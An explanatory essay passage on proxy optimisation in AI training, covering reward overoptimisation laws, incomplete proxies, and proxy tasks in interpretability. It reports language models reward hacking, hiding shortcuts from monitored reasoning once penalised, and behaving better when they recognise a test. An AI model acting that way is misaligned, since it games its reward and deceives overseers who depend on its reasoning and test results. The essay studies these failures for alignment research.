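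4. Extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Formally, $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to zero for some $p > 1$.

If extreme errors are instead rare enough, as when errors are normally distributed, and the true value is independent of the error and has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit.

A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the starting model's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from $10^{-18}$ to one in 100,000 adds more than 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The probabilities of the other responses barely change, so the average true value hardly changes unless true values are extreme too. In the formula for the best policy under a penalty, the sum $Z$ is infinite for such rewards, so no best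 policy exists. This result doesn't require independence. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would settle on policies so close to the starting model. They think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed. In a search for inputs that the larger reward model overrated, the highest reward found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Using that input 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but it is weak evidence about other rewards. Kwa and colleagues also concede that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

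### A proxy that leaves something out

Random error isn't necessary for a proxy to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that measures some things perfectly and ignores others. Their model has five premises:

1. The world has several attributes, and true utility rises with each.
2. Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
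3. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
4. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.
5. The optimiser eventually raises the proxy as high as resources allow.

If the optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts.

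The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance. One of his formulas can illustrate this numerically. Let $x$ stand for publications and $y$ for significance, where neither can fall below 0, the true utility is $x+y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The department starts at $x=2$ and $y=4$, with a utility of 6. As it trades significance for publications, utility rises to 6.64, then falls to 4.25 by the time $y$ reaches 0.

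Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *compactness* to prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large. It requires the feasible states at or above any given level of utility to form a closed and bounded set, with the lowest values in premise 3 set aside. In the example, $x$ can't exceed 4.32 however low $y$ goes, so publications can't make up for an unlimited loss of significance. If $y$ could fall to −10, utility would end at −5.68. Under compactness, optimising any proxy of this kind ends with utility below any given level if an ignored attribute can fall far enough.

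Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest values may not be low enough for any harm to occur. For example, a department that starts at $x=y=2$ still improves, from a utility of 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Putting $x+y$ through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 would violate compactness without changing the ranking of states or the bad choice that the proxy leads to.

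He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, some ignored attribute is above its lowest value. The proxy's optimum is then not the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some ignored attribute is above its lowest value now, and that any feasible state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then leads to a state worse than the starting one. The department that starts at $(2, 4)$ satisfies Actual Balance, and the one that starts at $(2, 2)$ doesn't.

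These conditions allow for bounded utility, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given that the ignored attributes fall to their lowest values, the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. It is useful because it shows what someone would have to establish about a real case. Neither version predicts when the decline begins, because both describe only where optimisation ends.

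*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it includes every attribute people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate state can cause misalignment. Suppose an agent can reach its real goal, worth 100 points, only once every 1,000 steps, while the proxy also gives 5 points for each step spent in an intermediate state. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step, so the agent stays in the intermediate state forever.

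Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. Neth replies that their method requires measuring how much each attribute matters in each state, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Stopping optimisation when outcomes get worse requires less knowledge, but someone still has to notice that they are getting worse.

### Over-optimised rewards

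Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such a decline in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, which gave the researchers a ground truth. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

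$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The formula implies that the gold score peaks and then falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The gold score peaked at a lower KL divergence with best-of-n sampling than with reinforcement learning. Larger language models had higher gold scores but about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so in this set-up it did no more than early stopping would have.

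Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of responses changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

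Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the optimiser learns about them only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the true gain is at most

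$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The 100 candidates help to show what the first term means. Picking the best of 100 costs 3.6 nats, for which the bound is 2.69. Someone who saw the true values would gain 2.51, and someone who saw the noisy scores would gain 1.77.

Because of the second term, a larger KL budget eventually stops helping unless the data also grow. The logarithm grows slowly, so when data are the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes roughly $10^{12}$ comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It describes how much true reward the data can support, but doesn't guarantee that true reward won't decline with a particular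 proxy.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change the relation between a proxy and what it stands for. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

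*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's safety report about a small training run, not part of any production model, that included a penalty on the model's reasoning. During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

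If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the silent ones rose from 11 to 46, while the open ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the open ones would have concluded that the model was improving. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Judging interpretability by its results

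Researchers also use proxies to choose between their own methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes judging methods by their results on *proxy tasks* rather than by how close they come to fully explaining a network. Under this proposal, a team first states how its work would help make advanced AI safe, then picks a task on today's models that would show progress. It tries simple methods first and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

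Part of their case is that the usual measures of closeness are weak. For example, a sparse autoencoder reproduces a network's activations with some error, but a lower error doesn't show whether the remaining error matters. Partial understanding can also be useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of the network to learn that the original result was unreliable. The 8 per cent is also a proxy for how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction may have had other effects.

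Critics object that the tasks are proxies too, so the harder researchers optimise for them, the less informative the results may be about safety. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to check their tasks regularly for flaws and replace any that stop tracking the goal. The critics reply that nobody can reliably tell when a task has stopped tracking the goal. Stopping optimisation once things get worse has the same weakness. The goal concerns future models, so there is no ground truth to compare with yet.

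Another objection is that, under this approach, research that reveals how a network works may lose support if it doesn't improve a score. Methods that examine a network's internals take more work than methods that only use its outputs, but they have to beat them on the same task. A method could also do well on a task while giving false explanations. One recent method trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words, and its developers warn that the descriptions may include things the activations don't contain.

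Defenders answer that time is short, and that developers should use a simple method if it solves a safety problem. The proposal also allows exploratory projects with a time limit, though some critics doubt that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work was for. The defenders have the better argument about choosing a tool for a known problem, but success on a task is not enough for explanations that have to hold in new situations.

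The danger also depends on how many methods researchers compare. Under the assumptions of the opening example, the winner's score overstates its true value by about 0.4 when they compare two methods and by 1.77 when they compare 100. Testing fewer methods reduces only this kind of error. If a task rewards something that safety doesn't require, even a comparison of two methods can favour the wrong one.
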